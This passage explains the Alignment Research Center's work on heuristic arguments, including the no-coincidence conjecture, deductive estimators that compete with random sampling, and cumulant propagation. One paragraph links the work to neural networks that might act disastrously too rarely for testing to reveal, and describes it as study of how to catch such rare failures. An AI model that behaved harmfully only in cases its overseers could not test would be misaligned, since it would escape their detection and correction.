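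One objection is that some coincidences happen for no reason, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, agrees. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, we should expect about ten to happen by chance. The principle applies only when such events happen much more often than chance predicts. He also says that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random reversible circuits.

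Neyman points out that a disproof could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. This addresses the concern that nobody could ever exhibit a counterexample, because a proof that a circuit has the property would also explain why it does. He also reports that when the center tried one proposed way of generating small circuits with the property, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them.

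The historical evidence is encouraging but informal. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes of the form 4k + 3 seem slightly more common than primes of the form 4k + 1. Mathematicians can now explain this heuristically, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they can't check their own bias.

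### Matching random sampling

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that for any type of computation, a deductive estimator with a short explanation of the computation's structure should do at least as well as random sampling in about the same time. If sampling runs the computation 1/ε² times, its average squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is a hundredth of the outputs' standard deviation.

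The explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the principle splits the input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value for one part and must estimate the average output over the other. The explanation is too short to list the answers for every value the estimator might receive.

Heuristic arguments could help most with rare events. If an event requires three independent things to happen, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^−18. Sampling the event directly would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million. This is why the center is interested in neural networks, which might do something disastrous too rarely for any test to reveal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on estimating such probabilities in language models with one to four layers.

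In other cases there is little structure to use. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only ten of its input bits, in no apparent pattern, and there is time for 512 runs. A deductive estimator that knows which bits matter can check 512 of the 1,024 combinations and assign 50% to each of the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle is only that deductive estimators can match sampling in general.

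In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported a deductive algorithm that competes with sampling, in theory and in practice, on a problem in geometry. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, it estimates what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of them. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a function that is 1 everywhere.
2. For each of the k directions in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 within 90 degrees of that direction and 0 elsewhere.
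3. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree d, where d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε².
4. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

With 100 dimensions and a budget equal to 10,000 samples, d is 2. The algorithm takes time proportional to kn/ε², as sampling does. The center extended the method to random formulas made of clauses like "(x or y)", estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy them. It also applied the method to the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. A permanent is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column.

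For neural networks with random weights, the Alignment Research Center uses cumulant propagation, which estimates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, up to the order that the time budget allows. In 2025 the center had demonstrated that this method competes with sampling and had sketched a proof. By June 2026 it described the algorithm as more efficient than sampling for a given average error, but its account gave no measurements.

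These successes are all averages over random problems, where the estimator needs no explanation of special structure. Trained networks do have such structure, and the center has only partial results for two-layer networks in which training adjusts just the second layer. Finding an explanation of that structure may also be hard. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that no fast observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. The center's answer is to record a network's structure as it forms during training. Its researchers say in the same account that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
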